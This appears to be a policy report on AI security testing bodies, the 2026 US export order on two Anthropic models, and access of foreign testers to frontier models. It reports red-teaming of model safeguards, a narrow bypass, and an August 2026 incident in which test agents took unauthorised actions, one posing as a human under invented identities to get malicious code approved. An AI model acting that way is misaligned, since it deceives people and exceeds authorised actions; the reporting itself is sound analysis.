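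Export controls can burden researchers who had no part in the danger, as the student satellite and the hacking-tool rule both show. Research exemptions can prevent much of this, but officials need to understand how researchers work to write good ones.

Finally, customers leave when they have an alternative, as Chinese operators had in French satellites. Most countries that want the best AI models have few alternatives, so they may keep cooperating with the United States even if they resent its rules. They would still have a reason to look for substitutes, as India did. American tests are easier to replace than American models, at least for open-weight systems.

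### Restricting goods and producing information

Security testing should cause less resentment than export controls do, as long as the tester only reports what it finds, because a test by itself doesn't block a sale or anything else. A French airline that can't import a part has to ground an aircraft, but a French official who distrusts a CAISI report can ignore it.

Testing also depends less than export control on every country taking part. One country that keeps selling a controlled machine can defeat all the others' controls. A good British test of a model remains useful even if no other country tests anything, so testing bodies can start with a small group and don't need a consensus.

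An export-control list can work even if some members privately think an entry is silly, provided they enforce it, but a test result is useless if nobody believes it. The closest equivalent in the regimes is the notice that a member has refused a licence, which other members can believe and act on, or ignore. Deliberations at Wassenaar are confidential, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, so outsiders can't easily count how often members act on each other's notices.

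International inspectorates are a better guide to whether countries act on findings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. One case is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and reports what it finds but can't punish anyone. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, the agency confirmed that Iran was at first still keeping to the terms. The United States reimposed sanctions anyway. It objected that the agreement was too weak and didn't cover missiles or Iran's role in the region, and a finding of compliance couldn't resolve those objections. Countries may likewise believe a test of an AI model and still disagree with the tester about what to do.

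Wasil and colleagues also describe what can happen without inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons relied on countries to report on themselves. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 employees, which came to light only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong ways to check compliance. This supports having independent testers, but not necessarily national ones like CAISI, which answers to one government. The IAEA answers to a board of 35 countries.

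The comparison with export controls fits much better once a government uses test results to decide who may have a model. The tester then becomes part of the control system, and foreign customers have the same reasons to worry as the satellite buyers did. Developers would also risk losing their foreign sales by handing over a model. This concern is more than theoretical because CAISI is in regular contact with the Commerce Department's export-control office.

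### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could use the British institute's change of purpose in February 2025 to test whether a security purpose reduces cooperation. If it does, the institute should have shared fewer methods and results with Kenya and Singapore after the change than before, while sharing as much or more with Australia and Canada. If it shared more with all four, the new purpose probably did little harm. Britain is a better case for this than the United States, where a new president changed much else at about the same time. Because the institute's work grew, researchers would need to compare the proportion of results it shared as well as the number.

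Another test would compare how officials respond to the two institutes' assessments. Both UK AISI and CAISI have assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers could ask officials in countries allied with neither the United States nor China which assessment they had read, whether they believed it and whether they had acted on it. Researchers could also show some officials the same findings under the other institute's name. If the name changed the officials' answers, the institute's reputation would explain the difference, because the method would be the same.

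Better data could also help with the older dispute. The satellite rules should have reduced American companies' sales most among buyers who wanted a Chinese launch, so a study of individual orders could compare those buyers with others. Using orders would also avoid the delay that makes the revenue figures hard to interpret. For AI testing, the equivalent records are the institutes' logs of what they shared and with whom. The institutes could publish yearly totals from these logs without revealing any test.

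## The 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models and the reaction abroad

For 18 days in June 2026, US export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. The department that imposed the controls also houses CAISI, so the episode gives some idea of what happens when one department both tests a model and decides who may use it.

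### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him as requiring a licence before either model went to any foreign country or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check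 its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models had the same abilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the administration's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites press reports that the company had about ninety minutes to respond and that some officials later considered the document that raised the alarm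 misleading.

Two weeks of talks followed. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at the G7 summit in France. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

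The status of Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on both models, but said the company was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported in July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 and that India was still waiting. Whether or not the controls had legally ended, foreign governments that wanted Mythos 5, the stronger model, apparently still needed American consent.

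When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give US government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and the safeguards, with Anthropic's staff to help.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious ways past the safeguards and share its fixes for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
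- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The commitments don't mention any foreign testing body, although Anthropic hoped they might become a template for global coordination. They will probably give CAISI and other American testers more to work with, but foreign governments will benefit only if those testers share what they find.

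### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list, after companies have had a chance to comment. It can act much faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a certain export.

The bureau had often used these letters to stop particular Chinese customers from getting chips or chipmaking equipment. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions letters to Nvidia as recently as 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented. Earlier letters had named a few risky buyers, while this one covered almost everyone who wasn't American.

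The order's breadth is also a poor match for the rule that Lutnick cited. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that rule concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to nurses in Canada and programmers in Japan, and he didn't explain how a foreign military might use the models. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

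Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The State Department therefore had no formal say in the order, although it has to deal with any allies who complain.

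### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, if a French engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, the law treats the code as exported to France. The rule clearly fits a model's trained parameters, but these stay on the company's servers and never reach ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the parameters alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

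The legal dispute concerns users abroad who only type questions into a model and receive answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology, because these users never see the model's code or parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology didn't by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

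The government could reply that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation, so access may eventually give away much of what the model can do. It could also argue that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something already subject to export controls, such as software for cyberattacks. This second argument is stronger for restricting particular answers than for banning the whole model, which mostly produces harmless text.

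A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. Whichever side has the better argument, foreign customers face the same kind of uncertainty as the satellite buyers did.

### What the safety tests counted for

According to Anthropic, its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its release. None found a universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The company concluded that the safeguards were substantially better than those of any earlier model on the market.

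If that account is right, two governments' testers had access to the model and found its safeguards strong, yet one of those governments pulled it from foreign markets three days after launch. The test results and the order could both have been reasonable. The testers' failure to find a universal method of bypassing the safeguards doesn't rule out a narrower one, which is what Anthropic says the Amazon report contained. Officials may have believed the testers and still thought a narrow gap too dangerous in such a capable model.

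The government had no published standard for deciding how dangerous a gap must be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that CAISI could already assess frontier models, but that nobody had specified which findings should lead to which restrictions. He distinguishes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. In that case, the case for the order looks weak if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed. Or they could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. This second approach is easier to apply, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. It also guards against waiting too long, since a government can't take back an ability that has already spread.

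Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for such gaps with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to score each way past the safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes an attacker and how easy it is to find. Testers in different countries could then at least describe a gap in the same terms, which would help with the problem the Network's guidance left open. But the named companies are all American, and a foreign regulator may not want developers to decide what counts as severe.

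Accounts of CAISI's part in the original decision conflict. Transformer had described its role as peripheral, but when members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was another office's job and pointed to CAISI. He didn't say what CAISI had found or when, so his answer doesn't establish that CAISI had advised in favour of the order.

CAISI's role in lifting the controls is better documented, but only by Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers then tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's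 *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

If CAISI thought the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong, its test alone can't explain why the department restricted the model on 12 June and released it on 30 June. The new filter, Anthropic's commitments or politics may have made the difference. Trump said after the G7 summit that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. His administration had been openly hostile before then. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order.

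Foreign officials would find it hard to judge between these explanations. Anthropic released only one sentence of CAISI's verdict, without a method or a score, and the White House had reportedly told CAISI that same month to stop publishing its findings. An official in Seoul who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was safe would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought.

### Tester and licensing office in one department

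CAISI and the export-control bureau both report to Lutnick, so the staff who can check a repair are in the same department as the staff who can lift a restriction. This is an advantage for customers abroad, and may be one reason the controls ended in less than three weeks.

But the arrangement also puts pressure on developers to take part in voluntary testing. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, since the testing process set up in June is voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the process. HSF Kramer had already asked how voluntary the process was after the Anthropic order.

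An American company has to deal with that threat in any case, but a foreign government faces a different problem. If CAISI reports a weakness in a model that German hospitals use, the German government has to consider both whether the report is correct and whether the US may then cut off access to the model. If it starts moving hospitals to another supplier, an outsider might think that Germany has accepted the test result when it is actually preparing for a cut-off.

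### What governments abroad objected to

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that powerful new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns", according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. He called this a shared challenge but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. He also said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

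After the order, the EU held talks with the White House about restoring access to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article is inconsistent about what the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost. It first says the agency was negotiating for access to Mythos before the order, then lists the agency among the organisations that the order cut off.

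Britain had more reason than most countries to expect an exemption, because its institute had helped test the safeguards. The Next Web reports, without naming a source, that Downing Street asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". Read literally, Lutnick's letter would also have required a licence before British testers could use Fable 5 again. If the report is true, Britain's role as a trusted tester gave it no special claim to use the models. The request also suggests that the British government's immediate concern was regaining access.

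French politicians reacted most angrily. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, lists several of their reactions. The member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch", and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. These politicians agree on little else, but several were possible candidates in an approaching presidential election, so they had a reason to speak strongly.

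Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, was calmer and did not dispute the American judgement about the model. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he told reporters in Ireland (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought Canada would be doing something wrong only if it failed to find other suppliers, and he linked this to the country's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canada's exports.

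S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said India was still asking to join Project Glasswing but couldn't wait for an answer. According to Gupta, Krishnan said the ministry could already test critical software using other models that were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. The report calls this an in-house testing capability, which could easily mislead, because Indian officials were using AI models to look for flaws in the government's own software, not testing whether the models were dangerous. Their programme is a substitute for an American product and provides little evidence of whether India would accept an American safety test.

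Krishnan also sought a promise. At a summit in Washington in late June, he said the Americans had assured India that they wouldn't cut off access to technology once they had provided it, which he described as an understanding (South Asian Herald, 2026). An Indian lawyer quoted by Gupta wanted something firmer, either the same treatment as allies or published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

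Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates kept working with the United States on AI supply chains that month. This is weak evidence of what they thought about the order, because a government could object to it and still cooperate.

### Companies with something else to sell

Some of the loudest warnings came from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", according to The Logic's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives*. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own computers. Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026) reported that the head of Sarvam in India warned against confusing the two and promoted his company as the country's answer in the same post. Both may well be right about the risk, but they would probably have said the same if the order had been justified.

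Customers' behavior would be better evidence. Gupta reports that Indian companies were increasingly considering open-weight models such as the Chinese GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run in India. Experts told the newspaper that companies that switched would be slow to return because they would have to test and certify their systems again. If many switched, the order would have moved Indian users from models that CAISI and UK AISI had tested before release to models that testers could examine only after release.

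Independent researchers in Europe disagreed about how to secure Europe's supply of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute didn't think Europe could match models like these and preferred to secure access through contracts, backed by the threat of trade measures.

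### The defence of the order

Christakis defends the order most carefully, though he criticises how the government acted. He argues that it wasn't aimed at European or other allies. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and seemed content when the shutdown affected Americans too. They had no obvious legal power to ban a product inside the United States. Emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat, the Defense Production Act is mainly a tool for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators can recall a drug. Export controls were immediately available, but they work by treating foreigners differently from Americans.

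He also points out that Europeans had long wanted governments to restrain dangerous models, and that European officials would have faced pressure to act on a similar warning. He doesn't defend the secrecy, the short deadline or the failure to warn allies. Nationality was also a poor way to decide who was dangerous, since the order barred a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

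This account of the government's motives is fairly persuasive, but it relies on press reports about private conversations. It also gives allies little reassurance, because if the United States has no legal way to stop a dangerous model for everyone, it will probably issue another export order next time, and that order will again name foreigners.

### Signs that cooperation continued

On 25 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU. Pax Silica is an American-led group set up in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands among the other new members. Estonia became an observer the same day. The National's *US expands Pax Silica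 consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also names Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, India and Britain as members, and reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI.

The EU had decided to join Pax Silica before Lutnick sent his letter, so the timing doesn't show that it forgave the US. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* describes weeks of argument among member states, with France complaining that the plan was an attempt to "colonize" Europe. At most, the decision to go ahead shows that the order wasn't serious enough to change the EU's mind. Governments that had just learned how much they depended on American technology may also have had more reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

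Pax Silica concerns supply chains, so it doesn't commit its members to accepting an American test. India's talks with the United States come a little closer to such a commitment. Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* reports that the two governments were discussing an orderly way to release advanced models, and that India asked for protection against sudden disruption. Such an agreement could include sharing test results before a model is released or restricted.

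### Losing supply or doubting the tests?

The Commission, Carney and Krishnan all objected to depending on a supplier that could cut them off. None of them claimed that CAISI's measurements were wrong, and in the first days they had no CAISI result to dispute. Their statements are therefore very poor evidence about trust in American testing, though they are good evidence about trust in American supply.

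A government that thinks Washington restricted Fable 5 for political reasons may still suspect that the same politics shaped the next CAISI report. To learn whether distrust spreads this way, researchers would need cases in which trust in Washington's export decisions and trust in CAISI's findings lead to different behaviour.

The most useful case would be one in which CAISI reported a serious weakness in an American model but the US government left the model on sale everywhere. If Canada then told its agencies to stop using the model without repeating the test, it would be relying on CAISI. If Canada instead ignored the report or insisted on testing the model first, fear of losing supply couldn't explain its response.

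Another export order, with the evidence sent to allies beforehand, would help explain the complaints of June 2026. If governments complained just as much, they probably cared mainly about supply. If they complained much less, the secrecy had been a large part of the problem. If their own experts read the evidence and disputed the measurements, that would be the first clear sign that allies disbelieved the evidence.

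Government files may already contain some evidence from June 2026. The British and European requests to Washington would show whether officials asked only for an exemption or also for the test results. Records from countries with their own testing bodies would show whether anyone checked Fable 5's new safeguards before civil servants resumed using it on 1 July.

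## Whether companies will hand models to another country's testers

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September, according to press reports, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, and Anthropic seems to have complied. No British law requires either company to show UK AISI anything. The institute's access depends on what companies expect to gain from its tests and how much they fear displeasing their own government.

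### What a foreign test is worth to a company

Outside testers find faults that a developer has missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI let both UK AISI and CAISI attack their safeguards in 2025. UK AISI wanted to help the developers secure their systems and to inform governments. A company could hire a private firm for much of this work, but few private firms have access to weapons scientists with security clearances who can judge whether a model's answer would work.

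Anthropic let British testers try a model before it had a formal agreement with the American institute, so British access did not originate with the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the American work would build on a pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Anthropic and UK AISI.

A government's test can also help a company abroad, because a hospital in Canada has little reason to take the company's own word about safety. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told Jackson he hoped the American agreement would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". Some evidence suggests that other governments pay attention. After UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries were keen to learn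 from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall was promoting the institute, so her account is somewhat weaker evidence.

The British institute had found that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. This supported Anthropic's account, because the company had given the same danger as its reason for holding the model back. The finding would have been more damaging to a company that had called its model harmless.

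Companies may also cooperate so that the British government has less reason to ask Parliament for powers over them. A minister instead told Parliament in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But Anthropic withheld a model less than three months later, probably for some reason other than a loss of respect for the institute, so respect may not be enough to secure access.

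### What it can cost

Testers can often use a model through the company's own servers, so they don't need a copy of the trained parameters. They still learn what the model can do, roughly when it will be released and how to get past its safeguards. Competitors would like to know its abilities and release date, and criminals would like to know how to get past the safeguards. Testing also takes time, and a company that expects a rival to launch next week won't want to wait.

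Testing also creates legal risks for companies. If UK AISI warned a company about a weakness and the company released the model anyway, lawyers for someone harmed by the model could try to obtain the warning. Export-control law adds a risk that applies only to foreign testers, since a new order could require a licence before they use a model.

Tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express, one agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code it had written to run on a live website. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the newspaper that the actions failed and the institute quickly stopped them. The developers had similar accidents in their own tests that summer, so this is no reason to think foreign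 testers are careless. But an American company would find it awkward to explain to American officials why its model had attacked someone while being tested in a government laboratory in London.

Each additional tester is less useful to a company than the last, because later testers mostly find what earlier ones found, yet each adds to the company's burden. A company acting only in its own interest would therefore give a model to its home government and one or two good foreign institutes, and politely put off everyone else. This is close to what happened with the first Mythos, which UK AISI tested but most of the Network never had access to.

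A company's home government also has far more ways to hurt it, as the June order showed. Britain could do little to an American developer except complain or try to pass a law.

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had let similar American organisations, but not UK AISI, test the model. The article adds that this was the first time the institute had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

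*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. This suggests the company wanted official consent before sharing the model abroad. It apparently didn't tell UK AISI this, since Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

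The best evidence of which models the institute had received is a September letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to a House of Commons committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His careful wording does not claim that the institute tests every such model, so it may still miss the most important one.

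### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited unnamed people. One of them, a senior official, said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the report and stressed that the institute still worked closely with both companies.

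The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra. UK AISI tested that model before its release in early September, around the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American agencies had already finished testing Astra, and the British only had to wait their turn. Or the request may have come after the Astra test, and the official may have exaggerated how settled the policy was. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the American request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Politico's report appeared more than three weeks after the launch, and the dates of the request aren't public.

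Making the British institute wait until American agencies finish testing can amount to refusing it access. If the agencies take 25 of the 30 days that the August framework allows them, and the company then launches on schedule, five days remain for British tests, repairs and a second round of tests. The institute would learn little before the model was in use.

It is also unclear which other models were affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Its subtitle counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication, so the second refusal is unconfirmed.

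The story broke at an embarrassing time for the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had spent that week at the United Nations in New York offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, with UK AISI in a leading role. He had also met President Trump two days before the story broke. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment.

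In a speech in London the following day, Narayan said Britain had been working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He may have avoided speaking of restoring access because ministers had never confirmed a general loss of it. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, but according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a meeting that King Charles III had hosted for AI developers, where ministers could talk to the companies' executives.

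Narayan confirmed less in his speech than the headlines suggested. He said UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he gave Bloomberg a forecast, saying he was very confident that "we will be able to test" the newest models. He didn't say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1.

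| Model | Developer | UK AISI's access, September–October 2026 | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release | The institute's director and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None in September | The institute's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly withheld | Nobody by name |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly withheld | Nobody by name |
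| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test by 12 October | The AI minister |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the policy may have started earlier. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from the launch to the reported reversal.

The British government has kept asking since then. At the end of November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of AI progress, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. UK AISI is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but none of this obliges companies to do anything.

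### The European Union's wait for Mythos

The EU has stronger legal powers than Britain but has had less access to American models. Its cybersecurity agency finally received Mythos 5, but with a different kind of access from UK AISI's. A cybersecurity agency can use such a model to look for flaws in European software, and Anthropic may be willing to allow that without wanting European officials to measure how dangerous the model is.

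Britain had more success than the European Commission in getting access to models, even though the Commission had stronger legal powers. This was probably because Britain's institute had worked with the developers since 2023, had more testers and couldn't fine anyone for what it found. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the Commission had only just gained its powers and hadn't yet demanded a model for testing.

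### Developers outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence concerns American companies, and other companies would have different incentives. Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada might gain more from a respected foreign test than OpenAI would, because fewer foreign customers know their models. Neither company's government is known to have asked it to keep models from British testers. A Chinese company might want a British test for the same commercial reason, but it would have to consider whether its government would object to giving an unreleased model to an institute that shares results with American allies.

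British ministers would like access to Chinese models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in September that Britain "needs access" to models from around the world so that it can regulate properly, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. He didn't announce any agreement with a Chinese developer. UK AISI has published tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but anyone could download those models, so the tests don't show that the developers cooperated.

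Open-weight models remove much of this problem, since foreign testers need nobody's permission once a model's weights are public. They can also run the model on their own computers, so the developer doesn't see what they ask it.

But they do all this too late to prevent the release, which matters more with an open-weight model. If testers find that a closed model helps people make nerve agents, the company can switch it off or improve its filters. With an open-weight model, people already have copies, and anyone with some skill can remove the safeguards. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It notes that Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt, and therefore likely to spread.

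Open-weight models are therefore both the easiest for foreign governments to test and the ones they have most reason to want early. A company that will publish its trained parameters in three weeks should lose little by showing them to a testing body now, apart from a short lead over its competitors. If open-weight developers still refused foreign testers, politics or a lack of interest in being tested would be a more plausible explanation than fear of leaks.

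### What decides access

In ordinary times, self-interest seems to be enough to make companies share models with another country's testers. American developers worked with UK AISI for years without being legally required to, and Anthropic started before it had a formal testing agreement with the US government. Britain offered companies skilled testers and some credibility abroad, and it did not impose fines.

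When a company's home government objects to foreign testing, the company will probably follow its government's wishes. The White House reportedly made a request, not an order, and Anthropic apparently complied within months of having two models pulled from the market. British ministers lobbied Washington as well as the companies, which suggests they also thought the home government's wishes came first. But a company that finds a foreign test inconvenient may welcome its government's request not to take part, and outsiders could not tell whether it was deferring to the government or doing what it already wanted. The Financial Times' sources, speaking before the White House's role became public, blamed a change among the companies.

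A law requiring access could help a company that wanted to cooperate, because the company could tell Washington it had no choice. The Commons committee wants Britain to remedy its "lack of statutory powers for model access" and warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The government hasn't committed itself. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, the day before Politico's story, saying only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

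A British law would be hard to apply to a case like Mythos 5.1, however. The committee accepts that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and had no British sales to lose. The United States could also use an export control to forbid the company from complying with a foreign demand. The company would then have to break one country's law or leave that country's market, and it is unlikely to leave the United States.

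A law requiring access might reduce what testers get. Developers have voluntarily given UK AISI model versions that the public can't use, along with the help needed to test them. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order required and have its lawyers answer testers' questions.

### A record of access

British MPs asked for better information long before the 2026 dispute. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had heard that developers weren't giving the institute unreleased models, despite agreeing to at Bletchley Park. It called on the next government to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons. It also wanted to know which models the institute had tested and how, what the institute had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result, according to Computer Weekly.

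Parliament still has trouble getting answers. On 7 September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had only just received a reply, which proposed a date when the committee's members would be unavailable (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

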